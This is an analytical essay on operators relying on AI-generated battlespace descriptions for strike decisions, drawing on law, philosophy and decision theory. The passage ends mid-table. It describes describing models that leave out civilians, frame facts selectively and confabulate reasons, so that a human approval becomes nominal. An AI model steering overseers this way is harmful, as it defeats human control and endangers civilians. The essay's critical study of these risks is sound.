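# Operators' dependence on model-generated descriptions of the battlespace

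## How sensor data becomes a written report for the person who decides

A model-generated description of the battlespace is an AI-written account of what sensors and other sources show about a place where armed forces fight or may fight. Its most important reader is the operator, the person who supervises a weapon system or authorises its action, usually called the commander where rank or legal responsibility matters. Militaries want these descriptions because their sensors collect more than people can watch. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024). Analysts went through such footage by eye until Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven Smart System, began to automate the work in 2017. Such software found and labelled objects. A language model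 can also describe the findings in sentences, so an operator could decide on an attack after reading only a paragraph.

### The picture and the report

The battlespace includes land, sea, air, outer space and computer networks, as well as the weather, the terrain, the radio spectrum and the people present, including civilians. (*AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for joint operations, has replaced "battlespace management" with "engagement space management", but "battlespace" remains common.) A sensor is any device that measures something in the battlespace, such as a camera, a radar or a receiver that picks up phone signals. When software finds a pattern in a measurement that looks like an object, it records a detection. A track is a chain of detections that software attributes to a single object, which lets a headquarters follow "vehicle 17" along a road for an hour.

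Data fusion joins the output of several sources. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states". An entity can be a truck, a person or a whole situation, and its state is whatever one wants to know about it, such as position, type or allegiance. The JDL model, which began as a US military scheme in the late 1980s, sorts these estimates into levels: signals, individual objects, relations among objects, and likely courses of events, with a further level for the system's own performance. The paper includes determining which data are relevant as part of the fusion problem, so selection starts long before any model writes a description.

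The results usually go onto a common operational picture, a display of relevant information, typically on a map, that several headquarters share. A situation report accompanies it, giving a short account of what has happened and how things stand. Soldiers have long written such reports to set formats, which, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Reconnaissance Reports Guide*, simplify and speed the flow of information from the people who collect it. One common form for an enemy sighting has fields for size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment, but none for civilians. So human reports are selective too, but the form fixes much of the selection beforehand, and anyone can see what it includes by reading it.

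### What the models do

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, calculating from the text so far what is likely to come next. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Given a stack of reports and a request for 120 words, it produces a fluent summary. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a handbook and a mission report, and found that it kept the essential points through several changes of length and format. When they repeated a conversation about possible uses on another day, they got different suggestions for no apparent reason. The model they used is now several generations old, but most systems still pick each word partly at random, so the same reports can yield two different summaries. An ordinary summary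 also doesn't list what it omits. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can present false information confidently and make up justifications for it.

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text. One part converts a picture into numbers that the language part can process alongside words, and the model learns which words go with which visual patterns by training on images paired with text. An ordinary object detector can report only the categories on its list, but vision-language models can deal with things outside any predefined set, as *DroneGround* (2026) explains. This is useful, but it also means the vocabulary isn't fixed, so the same object may be described as "a crate", "a long box" or "a possible munitions case". *Keeping it Local, Tiny and Real* (2025) discusses using models small enough to run on a robot's own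 hardware to write reports automatically, which means a drone could in principle send text and no video.

### Six hours of video, 120 words

In this invented example, a headquarters suspects an armed group of storing rockets in a walled compound at the edge of a town. A drone circles overhead from 06:00 to noon, filming at 30 frames a second and producing 648,000 frames.

The six hours of video are incomplete before any software analyzes them. The camera cannot see indoors or under the trees, it records no sound, and it misses the rear courtyard while the crew is zoomed in on the front gate. The officer who scheduled the flight chose the six hours, and the crew chose where to point the lens. Engineers chose how much to compress the video for the radio link, which determined how much fine detail reached the ground. These limits and choices affect even a raw feed, meaning sensor output that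 a person watches without a model's selection or summary.

Next, a detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in the frames, attaches a label from a fixed list (person, car, truck) and gives the box a score between 0 and 1. Only boxes that score above 0.6 pass to the next stage. At 09:20 two small figures run along the shaded rear wall. They score 0.4, so the rest of the system receives no record of them.

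An engineer set that threshold, probably months earlier and for a sensible reason. *Upstream Data Fusion* (Newman and Mitzel, 2013) explains that designers usually tune each sensor system on its own and set thresholds fairly high, which limits false alarms and processing load but loses faint objects. Such systems also tend to discard data marked as corrupted, even though those data might have supported or contradicted another sensor. The paper describes a remedy developed at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, which is to tap the data close to the sensor, set thresholds very low, and reject false alarms later by comparing sensors, viewing angles and moments in time. This method recovers faint objects only if something else corroborates them.

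Tracking software then links the surviving boxes from frame to frame. For each track, it passes on positions, speeds, times and one cropped image; everything else stays in an archive. A developer set the software to close any track after thirty seconds without a detection, so a man who walks under an awning and comes out nine minutes later gets a new track number and counts as two people. At noon the table holds 41 tracks of people and 7 of vehicles.

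Reports and database entries come in at this point. A search rule collects whatever concerns the area within 300 metres of the compound and is less than 30 days old. It finds three items:

- an informant's statement from three weeks ago that the compound holds rockets
- a recent entry in a target database, "suspected weapons store"
- a record that a phone linked to the armed group was active in the area at 07:30

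An aid agency's message that displaced families had moved into the compound is seven weeks old, so the search misses it. The staff member who wrote the search rule excluded the message without knowing it existed. The search does find an informant's statement and a database entry, but the entry is based on the statement, so one source looks like two. Newman and Mitzel warn of the same fault in sensor networks. If outside information is already in the data, the fusion process can count it repeatedly as though it were new and independent.

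The describing model, which turns all this into text, receives the track table, the 48 cropped images and the three records, with an instruction to report the situation in at most 120 words. That allows two and a half words per track, even without mentioning the informant or the phone, so the model has to leave out nearly everything. A developer or staff officer chose the limit, but no person chose which facts to drop. That depends on the model's training, the wording of the instruction and some chance. Research on drone navigation already uses similarly tight limits. *Think Like a Pilot* (2026) limits its model to fewer than 30 words. In *Autonomous Navigation of Cloud-Controlled Quadcopters in Confined Spaces* (2025), a small vision-language model turns camera frames into short descriptions, which a central language model uses, along with object detections, to steer the aircraft. Both systems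 reduce images to a few words, though neither involves weapons.

The operator reads the 120 words and approves or refuses a strike on the compound's north building. The video, tracks, records and other data behind the text may still be on a server, but nothing in the text directs the operator to the rear wall at 09:20. With ten minutes to decide, the operator cannot watch six hours of video in case the text left something out.

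### Which part the machine has taken over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work that people and machines share into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. Over the compound, the first two stages run almost without people. The camera and detector acquire the information, and software analyses it by tracking objects, merging records and writing the text. The operator alone makes the decision in the third stage, so an army with this system could truthfully say that a person makes every decision to strike. A crew carries out the fourth stage.

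Within the first stage, Parasuraman and colleagues separate highlighting from filtering. Highlighting draws attention to some items and leaves the others in view, as when software puts a red box around a truck on the video. Filtering passes on only the chosen items. A 120-word text is very heavily filtered. Parasuraman and colleagues also hold that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. The operator here judges a piece of writing, which is a different job from watching the footage.

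Commanders have long depended on other people's analysis. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The describing model takes over part of this work, which already stood between the commander and the evidence.

### Two true descriptions of one compound

A description states what the situation is, while a recommendation states what to do about it. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly sort military decision support into description and analysis, prediction, and prescription. They add that one system can do several of these, and that some systems present information without suggesting any action. Developers can also combine the two. The instruction in *Think Like a Pilot* requires the form "Status: [State]. Next: [Action]", so each output both describes the scene and recommends an action.

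"Strike the north building before 14:00" is plainly advice, and an operator knows that advice can be turned down. Suppose instead that the text on the compound contains no advice at all. It might begin like this:

> This site is a suspected weapons store. At 07:12 a truck arrived and four men carried eleven long crates into the north building. At 07:30 a phone linked to the armed group was active in the area. A man stood on the roof for fifty minutes. An informant has reported rockets at this site.

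Or like this:

> The compound is walled and apparently inhabited. Three women drew water and hung out washing during the morning. At 07:12 a truck delivered eleven crates, contents unknown. Three weeks ago one informant alleged that the compound holds rockets. No other source confirms this.

Both descriptions are true to the underlying data, and a sentence-by-sentence check would find no errors in either. But the reader is more likely to approve after reading the first, and to refuse or at least delay after reading the second.

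Part of the difference is selection, the choice of which facts enter a description. The first text omits the women, and the second omits the phone and the man on the roof. The other part is framing, which is the category, order, emphasis and expressed certainty that a text gives to the facts it includes. Both versions mention the crates, but the first puts them straight after the words "weapons store", while the second describes their contents as unknown. Both include the informant's claim, but only the second gives its age and notes that no other source supports it. Selection and framing overlap, since leaving out the age of a claim is also selection on a small scale, but the distinction affects what an operator can do. An operator who doubts the framing of the crates can ask for the video from 07:12, but a reader of the first text has no particular reason to ask about women at a water tank.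 Neither version could have mentioned the two figures at the rear wall, because information about them never reached the model.

### The right to decide

Neither text takes away any of the operator's decision right, the formal authority to approve, refuse or stop an action. People who worry about such systems usually ask for meaningful human control, which goes beyond formal authority and requires that the people in charge have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a human in the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement, and they describe concern that decision-makers will become "rubber stamps".

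The operator may think hard, have enough time and feel free to refuse, yet still be judging from a description that leaves out the women in the compound. This differs from rubber-stamping, in which the operator approves without thinking. Does the right to decide keep its meaning when a machine selects and frames what the operator sees? If it loses some of that meaning, how much could access to the underlying data restore?

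## Arguments over whether the decision is still the operator's

The standard example of someone who decides without controlling anything is a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. It comes from *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises new weapons and coined the phrase "meaningful human control". The person has the full right to decide, since nothing happens until they press the button, but they have no grounds for pressing it except the light.

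An operator who has a 120-word description of a compound has much more information than one who has only a light, but people disagree about whether it is enough and of the right kind.

### What the operator has to know

Article 36 (2014) named the information available to the people responsible for a weapon, about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, as a key factor in control. Two years later Article 36 (2016) listed four elements of control:

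- technology that people can predict, rely on and understand
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context of use
- human judgement in time to matter, with a chance to intervene
- accountability

The context includes whether civilians are present. The list does not require a commander to watch the video. Article 36 accepts that the information may come from "wider human and technological systems", as long as it is combined somewhere into an understanding good enough for an informed judgement. The difficulty is that a person who has read that the compound is "a suspected weapons store" will probably feel well informed, whether or not they are.

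*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) argues that control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suits the context. The operator therefore needs to know about both the compound and the model describing it, including, for instance, how often the model leaves out people standing in the shade.

A more exact test comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow it from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it would have changed had the facts been different. Suppose an operator relies on some method to learn whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the fact if two things hold:

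- if no children were present, the method would not report any
- if children were present, the method would report them

If the model behind the text that opened with the weapons store and left out the three women reports only signs of weapons, the text fails the second half of the test, even though every sentence in it is true. The model would have produced the same text if the women had stayed away, or if thirty children had been playing by the water tank. A sentence-by-sentence check can't reveal this, because it compares the text with the scene as it was, while tracking depends on how the text would have differed if the scene had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that people may have to set a reasonable threshold, short of perfection, for how reliably a system must respond.

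Their first condition for meaningful human control requires the system to track facts and to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software separate a person from the effect. Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

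Neither condition specifically mentions the operator. A system can track the reasons of its designers or of legislators, so an attack could be under meaningful human control while the person who approves it contributes nothing. Annett and Giordano (2026) propose something close to this in *Synthesized Command & Control*. They would build the commander's intent and constraints into the system so that both apply continuously, instead of relying on a person's occasional approval. In the compound case, a staff officer could instruct the model always to report signs of civilian life. That would be an improvement, but the staff officer, rather than the operator, would then control whether the women appear in the description.

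The two conditions can also fail without anyone being careless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions, and commanders who accept that duty but overestimate the machine. Each group has half of what tracing requires, and no single person has both. The arrangement over the compound looks much like this. The engineer who set the detection threshold knew that it would lose faint figures, and probably never thought about this strike. The operator feels responsible for the strike but has never heard of the threshold. Turning such conditions into engineering has been slow. Three years later, *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that tracking and tracing gave designers high-level requirements, but that nobody had yet specified the general properties a system needs to meet them.

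### Checking a machine that does what people cannot

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with human supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where a computer ran the equipment and a person watched for faults. Companies installed the computer because it could do the job better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that it was doing the job properly.

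Bainbridge argues that a person monitoring a computer's decisions has an impossible task. The computer can decide faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge more generally whether the results look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't adequate, the person has no good basis for judging that either.

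The describing model fits this pattern closely. The army uses it because nobody has time to watch all the video, which also means nobody can check its text against all the video before approving. The operator can judge whether the text is plausible, but that would not have distinguished the two descriptions of the compound, since both were plausible.

Bainbridge also describes a slower loss of skill. People retrieve knowledge well only if they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, an analyst who has spent five years watching drone footage can recognise a courtyard where a family lives, but a successor who has read only descriptions may not, even with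 the video open. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point, saying that unskilled monitors wouldn't know what they were looking at or what to look for.

Skilled people also need time to catch up. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in at short notice acts on minimal information. A link to the raw feed is therefore less useful to an operator who opens it one minute before the deadline than to one who has followed the compound all morning.

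She does offer a solution. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees can't go back through the steps to find where the disagreement starts. An army that bought a describing model for its speed may not want to slow it down.

Part of the paper doesn't carry over to an operator who judges one proposed strike at a time. That part rests on studies of vigilance, which found that people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens, whereas this operator is alert. The checking problem applies to an alert operator just as much, because it doesn't depend on boredom.

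### A person still makes the final decision

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes the most direct case that the decision has moved away from the operator. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic, a philosopher, writes about agents, which are language models with tools, a memory and a control loop that let them plan a task, carry out a step, look at the result and choose the next step. A commander might tell an agent that a hostage is in one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent could then search every camera's footage for the colour of the hostage's clothes.

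Davidovic picks out four features that make agents useful for combining battlefield data:

- Initiative: an agent can send another sensor to look, and it determines when to consult a person.
- Interpretation: it can reconcile a drone video showing four vehicles with a patrol's report of "a small convoy".
- Goal-directedness: it breaks a commander's order into sub-goals and reorders them as events change.
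- Dynamic memory: it can raise its estimate of a threat because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush.

She argues that each of these moves authority from people to the machine. She uses "authority" to mean both the power to make morally important choices and the duty to form the beliefs behind them.

She considers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent, but she replies that its changing sub-goals and memory put too much distance between their intentions and any particular strike. The second is that people could supervise the agent as it works, but it processes so much that they would need another AI system to help, and because that system would also be interpreting, Bainbridge's problem would recur. The third, which most people would raise first, is that a human still makes the final decision.

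She answers that the human's judgement has to help explain what happened, and that being a necessary step isn't enough. In her analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith. The officer's omission explains why an innocent person faced trial, and the prosecutor's signature explains hardly any of it. A short summary by Davidovic applies this to the strike and places the decision at some point before the button is pressed.

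Davidovic's analogy establishes less than she wants. Because the officer is human, it shows that selecting evidence can take a decision away from someone, but not that machines do this more than people. It also depends on the officer leaving out an alibi. Suppose instead that the officer passes on everything relevant and the prosecutor charges a guilty person. The evidence still explains the charge, as it should, and nobody would deny that the prosecutor decided. So a decision can depend entirely on evidence that somebody else assembled and still belong to the person who makes it. The problem in Davidovic's version is that the alibi, which the prosecutor would have treated as conclusive, could not affect the result. This is a failure of tracking, which only some descriptions have.

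Her reply is therefore a valid objection to any description that leaves out something the operator would have acted on. It doesn't support her broader claim that reasoning over data chosen by an agent is never human judgement in a substantive sense. It also ignores the standard of proof. A prosecutor who charges only on strong evidence will treat the same file differently from one who charges on a hunch, and that difference comes from the prosecutors rather than the file.

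These doubts weaken her argument more than her practical conclusion. She thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She wants governments to stop treating the final signature as the main safeguard and to put more effort into testing, technical limits that no language model interprets, and rules on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

### Commanders have always decided from summaries

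The strongest objection to this line of argument is that if deciding from someone else's selection of information means not deciding, then commanders gave up deciding long ago. A general doesn't interview the informant or count the trucks. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes the US Army's planning process as organised information asymmetry, in which the staff filter what comes in and pass on what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly concede that pilots can't avoid relying on engineers, inspectors and mechanics they have never met. Descriptions written by people have also misled commanders, with fatal results.

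The objection defeats the claim that selection alone destroys control. It doesn't show that replacing an analyst with a model changes nothing, because the two differ in several ways that affect the person reading their descriptions.

A commander can ask an analyst whether anyone looked behind the rear wall, and the analyst can reply that nobody did. A good analyst may mention it unasked. A commander can question a model more freely, since it doesn't tire or resent repeated questions, but the model over the compound never received the video. If asked about the rear wall, it can report that it has no tracks there, which sounds like "nobody was there" but means only that nothing passed the threshold. If asked why it left out the women, it generates a reason that may have little to do with how it produced the text. Analysts also invent reasons after the fact, but an analyst who watched the footage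 remembers more than they wrote down. Engineers could narrow this gap by letting the model search the archived video when the operator asks, though the operator would still have to think of asking.

Analysts also answer for what they write, with their name, rank and career at stake and some share in the legal duties that surround an attack. Fear of being wrong may make them hedge too much, but it gives them a reason to mention the aid agency's message. Nobody can discipline a model, so blame passes to a developer, to the staff officer who wrote the instruction, or to the operator. Article 36 wants accountability to cover the wider system that produces information about the context, and an army could do this by requiring a named officer to vouch for each description. That officer would face Bainbridge's checking problem in the operator's place. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine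 Age Warfare*, sees the most pressing ethical danger in commanders who let such systems become a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. Commanders can use a staff officer as a pretext too, but the officer can object.

Errors that many units share are harder to deal with. If ten headquarters each have an analyst with a one in ten chance of not recognising washing on a line as a sign that people live in a building, and the analysts err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten instead use the same model, with a one in ten chance that its training left it with this blind spot, the expected number of headquarters that miss the sign is still one, but there is a one in ten chance that all of them miss it. A higher headquarters comparing their reports would then take their agreement as confirmation. The real difference is smaller, because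 analysts go through the same schools and read the same doctrine, so their errors aren't independent. Developers can also correct a shared fault everywhere at once after somebody finds it. But disagreement between analysts is one of the ways people find such faults, and a common model removes it.

Matei and Reed repeat public reports that Maven Smart System, the US military's main data and targeting platform, cut the time for processing satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to less than a minute. Twelve hours of staff work leaves time for a phone call, a second opinion or a change of mind. A commentary in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, predicts that people will have less control over timing as the kill chain speeds up, and that human delay will degrade the performance of the whole system. Under that pressure, an operator who stops to ask questions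 becomes the bottleneck. Faster processing could equally give the operator eleven spare hours to look at the images. The outcome depends on how the army uses the time it saves, and so far speed has mostly been promoted as a way to strike sooner.

### When less information gives more control

Matei and Reed argue that summaries are more than a necessity, because a commander who receives less material commands better if it is the right material. They cite research on information overload by the communication scholars Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who say that decisions improve as people receive more information, up to a point, and then get worse. An operator with ten minutes to review six hours of video could watch one thirty-sixth of it at normal speed, and would very likely miss the women at the water tank. A description that mentions them gives this operator more control than the raw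 feed does.

This argument seems right, and anyone who holds that control requires seeing everything has to answer it, but it depends on the words "the right material". Matei and Reed open with a scene near Bakhmut in Ukraine, in which an intelligence officer sees an alert about a suspected armoured column that the software suggests may be an artillery staging point. The officer requests a strike without needing the full video, and moments later it hits a ravine. Matei and Reed present this as mission command working as it should, yet the scene ends before anyone finds out what was in the ravine. Their evidence for the benefits is mainly about how fast systems process data, which doesn't show whether the selection was good. They acknowledge that people tend to overtrust AI, and that commanders who can see everything may be tempted to micromanage.

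In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell compared sources of information by how well a person could make decisions with each. Suppose a summary is made only from a body of data. Blackwell's theorem implies that a reader who makes the best possible use of the data can never do worse with the data than with the summary, whatever decision they face and whatever they value, because they could produce the summary themselves and act on it.

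The theorem doesn't contradict the overload argument, because it applies to an ideal reader who has unlimited time, misses nothing and knows how to interpret the data. A model that has learned from thousands of labelled radar images can describe things that most operators could never see in the image themselves, so they learn more from the text. The theorem does rule out the claim that summarising improves the information itself. A summary helps by saving the reader time or by supplying skill the reader lacks, and anyone who claims that it helps should be able to specify which.

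Blackwell's comparison also implies that two summaries of the same data often can't be ranked, because each is better for some decisions. In the case of the compound, the text about crates and phones is better for finding rockets, and the text about women and washing is better for estimating how many people a strike would kill. The operator needs both kinds of fact for one decision. A description can be excellent for the purpose its designers tested it on and still be a poor basis for approving an attack.

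### Three hundred sites

A person or model describing the battlespace can steer an operator without lying about its methods. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show how in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must report the result honestly. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30 people after a perfect one. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each defendant with such a result is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge, who reasons perfectly and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, convicts all 60.

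The same arithmetic works for targets. Suppose that an operator must decide on 300 sites, of which 180 are military and 120 civilian. The operator knows these totals but not which site is which, and approves a strike only if the probability that a site is military is at least 90 percent. A describer reports on each site. The number of approvals then depends on how it reports:

| How the describer reports | Sites it calls military | Share of those that are military | Approvals | Civilian sites approved |
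|---|---|---|---|---|
| It calls every site military | 300 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| It describes every site correctly | 180 | 100% | 180 | 0 |
| It calls only the 100 clearest military sites military | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| It calls all the military sites military, and 20 civilian ones | 200 | 90% | 200 | 20 |
| It calls all the military sites military, and 21 civilian ones | 201 | 89.6% | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row gives the highest number of approvals that any describer can obtain from this operator. The operator always follows the 90 percent rule, and the rule is strict. Yet anyone with the describer's reports could write down all 300 decisions in advance, so the describer has determined every outcome.

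The operator's loss is larger than 20 mistakes out of 200 may suggest. Someone who approves at 90 percent but not below treats one strike on a civilian site as canceling out nine strikes on military sites. By that standard, the 180 correct strikes add 180 and the 20 wrong ones subtract nine times 20, or 180. The total is zero, the same as if the operator had refused all 300. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result in their courtroom example, where the judge who convicts is always exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. With the full data and time to read them, the operator would have reached 180. Blackwell's theorem allows for such a loss, which in this case is 180.

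The prosecutor's wish for convictions explains the investigation's pattern, but a describing model can have the same effect without any motive, because the operator's decisions depend only on how often it calls each kind of site military. A model could acquire a fixed tendency innocently. Its developers may have asked for a system that never misses a military site and accepted some false alarms in return. Its training images may have shown walled compounds with trucks mostly as military bases, or a staff officer may have told it to "report threats". Any of these could lead it to call one civilian site in six military. It needn't be the same 20 sites each time, because a one in six chance for each civilian site has the same effect on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender can't alter the result once it is in, which may be more realistic for software that follows the same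 procedure every time than for a human prosecutor.

The example also shows that the operator keeps some control. If the operator demanded 95 percent certainty, the describer could call at most nine civilian sites military before losing every approval, and at 99 percent only one. Because the standard of proof limits these errors, Davidovic goes too far in calling human judgement ineffectual here. But this protection depends on knowing the describer's error rate. Suppose the operator believes that the model miscalls 20 civilian sites when it actually miscalls 60, and so calls 240 sites military. An operator who judges each report separately and keeps no count approves all 240, believing that 90 percent are military when the true figure is 75 percent. Every one of these approvals breaks the operator's own rule, but no single description shows it. A count would expose the error, because the operator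 expected only 200 such reports. But the operator would need to know how many of the sites are military to make that check, and a real operator seldom would.

The describer in the second row is always right. It also determines every outcome, but no sensible operator would complain about it, so determining the outcome can't by itself take the decision away from the operator. The operator in the fourth row has lost something because 20 sites have features that would have led to a refusal, and the operator has no way to learn about those features.

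### Putting a number on the operator's share

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* describes people's mental dependence on machines as a spectrum, and treats how much independence to keep as a value judgement that needs to become more precise. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure that independence. They ask what responsibility a person has when all the information about an event comes through a machine. They measure causal responsibility, which is how much the person actually contributes to the outcome. This can differ from the duties that go with the job, so a person may take full legal blame for a result they hardly influenced.

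The measure uses entropy, a standard quantity for uncertainty. Entropy is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Let Z be the outcome, here whether the operator approves a site, and let Y be the machine's output. Then:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the machine's output is known, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ratio H(Z|Y)/H(Z) is the share of uncertainty that the output doesn't remove, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human. A value of 1 means that the outcome is unrelated to the output, and 0 means that the output determines it.

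Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system in which a machine and a human each observe a different property of an object and try to tell targets from non-targets. The human's share falls below 20 percent when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the human, and is close to 0 when the machine is three times as good. When the two are equally good, the share is between 40 and 60 percent if both are skilled, and between 60 and 80 percent if both are poor, since the human has little reason to rely on a poor machine. The share also rises when the human weighs mistakes very differently from the designers. It is the same whether the human must approve each attack or can only stop one. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

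The operator of the 300 sites has no source of information other than the description, so the description determines the decision. H(Z|Y) is therefore 0, and so is the operator's share.

If the operator refuses a random tenth of the sites described as military, perhaps by rolling a ten-sided die, they approve 180 of the 300 on average, so H(Z) is about 0.971 bits. Each of the 200 sites described as military has a 10 percent chance of refusal, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The other 100 have no uncertainty, so H(Z|Y) is two thirds of 0.469, or 0.313. The share is 0.313 divided by 0.971, about 0.32.

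By this measure, the operator's share of causal responsibility has risen from zero to nearly a third. But the die roll is unrelated to whether a site is civilian or military. On average it spares 2 civilian sites and 18 military ones, and by the operator's own values the result is still worth zero. Another operator might open the underlying data, find all 20 civilian sites among the 200 and refuse only those. That operator would also refuse a tenth of the sites described as military and approve 180, so the formula would give the same share, 0.32, even though this operator caught every mistake.

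The formula can also give a conscientious operator a share of 0. If the describer is always right, and the operator studies each site independently and is always right too, the two never differ, and the operator's share is 0. In its general form, the formula also counts everything the machine acquired, including its sensor data, as the machine's contribution. An operator who watched every minute of the drone's video and then decided by a consistent rule would still score 0, because the video and the rule together determine the outcome.

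The measure therefore detects whether decisions depart from what the machine's output would predict, but not whether the operator understood the site or had a good reason for departing. Douer and Meyer built it to compare system designs. Their weapon example assumes a rational human who knows how good the machine is, which excludes the die, and they warn that the general model also assumes that conditions stay stable. Their later paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), compares the computed values with how people behave. An army that wanted to use the measure would need to record which refusals were correct as well as how many there were. Without that record, it could raise its operators' scores by making their decisions less consistent.

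A low score is still worth investigating, since it shows that someone could have predicted the decisions without consulting the operator. According to Douer and Meyer, people have a significant share only when they contribute something the machine lacks, such as better judgement about what to do or an independent source of information. The operator at the compound has a standard of proof, ten minutes and a text, but no independent source to check the text against.

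## What law and policy require, and what current systems show

The main legal rule on checking a target is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. It obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. An operator who reads that a compound is a suspected weapons store, thinks hard and approves a strike has made a decision but has not verified the target. Any verification happened earlier, and the operator depends on it having been done well.

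### Everything feasible

When they joined, several states explained what they take "feasible" to mean. Britain's 1998 statement defines it as whatever is "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances, humanitarian as well as military. With ten minutes to decide, the operator at the compound can't practicably watch six hours of video. But it takes seconds to ask the describing model whether any of its cropped pictures of people show women or children. If the software allows it, the operator could also open the video at 07:12 and spend a minute looking at the crates.

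Article 57 also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and it requires forces to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. Both duties depend on facts about civilians. Even if the text that opened with the weapons store is entirely right about the rockets, the operator can't use it to judge whether the harm would be excessive, because nothing in it suggests that anyone lives there.

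The law doesn't require commanders to look at everything themselves. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, published a commentary on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1987. In it, the ICRC accepts that people who order attacks rely on what others report and can't know every target personally. If they have even a slight doubt, they must ask for more information and, if necessary, order more reconnaissance. Under the protocol itself, a person or house whose status is in doubt counts as civilian.

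These rules depend on doubt reaching the person who decides. They work well when a description states its gaps, as in "No other source confirms this," because the reader then has a doubt to act on. But a model can leave out that doubt without stating anything false. Someone who reads a smooth paragraph about crates, a phone and an informant has no such doubt, so the duty to ask for more information never begins.

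### Whether the data on the server were "available"

Courts judge commanders on what they could have known at the time. The rule goes back to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had his troops devastate the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not, and in 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had been unnecessary. It convicted Rendulic on other charges but acquitted him on this one because the situation as he saw it could have justified the order.

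Later versions of the rule require more of the commander. Britain's statement refers to information "from all sources which is reasonably available to them at the relevant time". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić over the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo. The tribunal considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available". Under that test, a commander who ignores an available report can't plead ignorance of its contents.

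These formulas predate models that describe the battlespace, and they don't settle whether a fact counts as available when a system holds it but leaves it out of a description. If only what reaches the commander counts, an army could reduce what its commanders answer for by cutting the word limit on descriptions from 120 to 60. If everything on the server counts, the operator answers for two figures by the rear wall at 09:20 whom no person has ever seen. The British wording excludes both extremes, because "all sources" covers more than the description and "reasonably" limits the duty to much less than the whole archive.

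What remains is a question of effort, and the answer differs from fact to fact. For the operator who read the text about the weapons store, a sensible application might look like this:

| What the text left out | Where it was | What the operator would have to do | Reasonably available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three women drawing water and hanging out washing | Video, and the cropped images the model received | Ask about civilians, then open the images | Yes |
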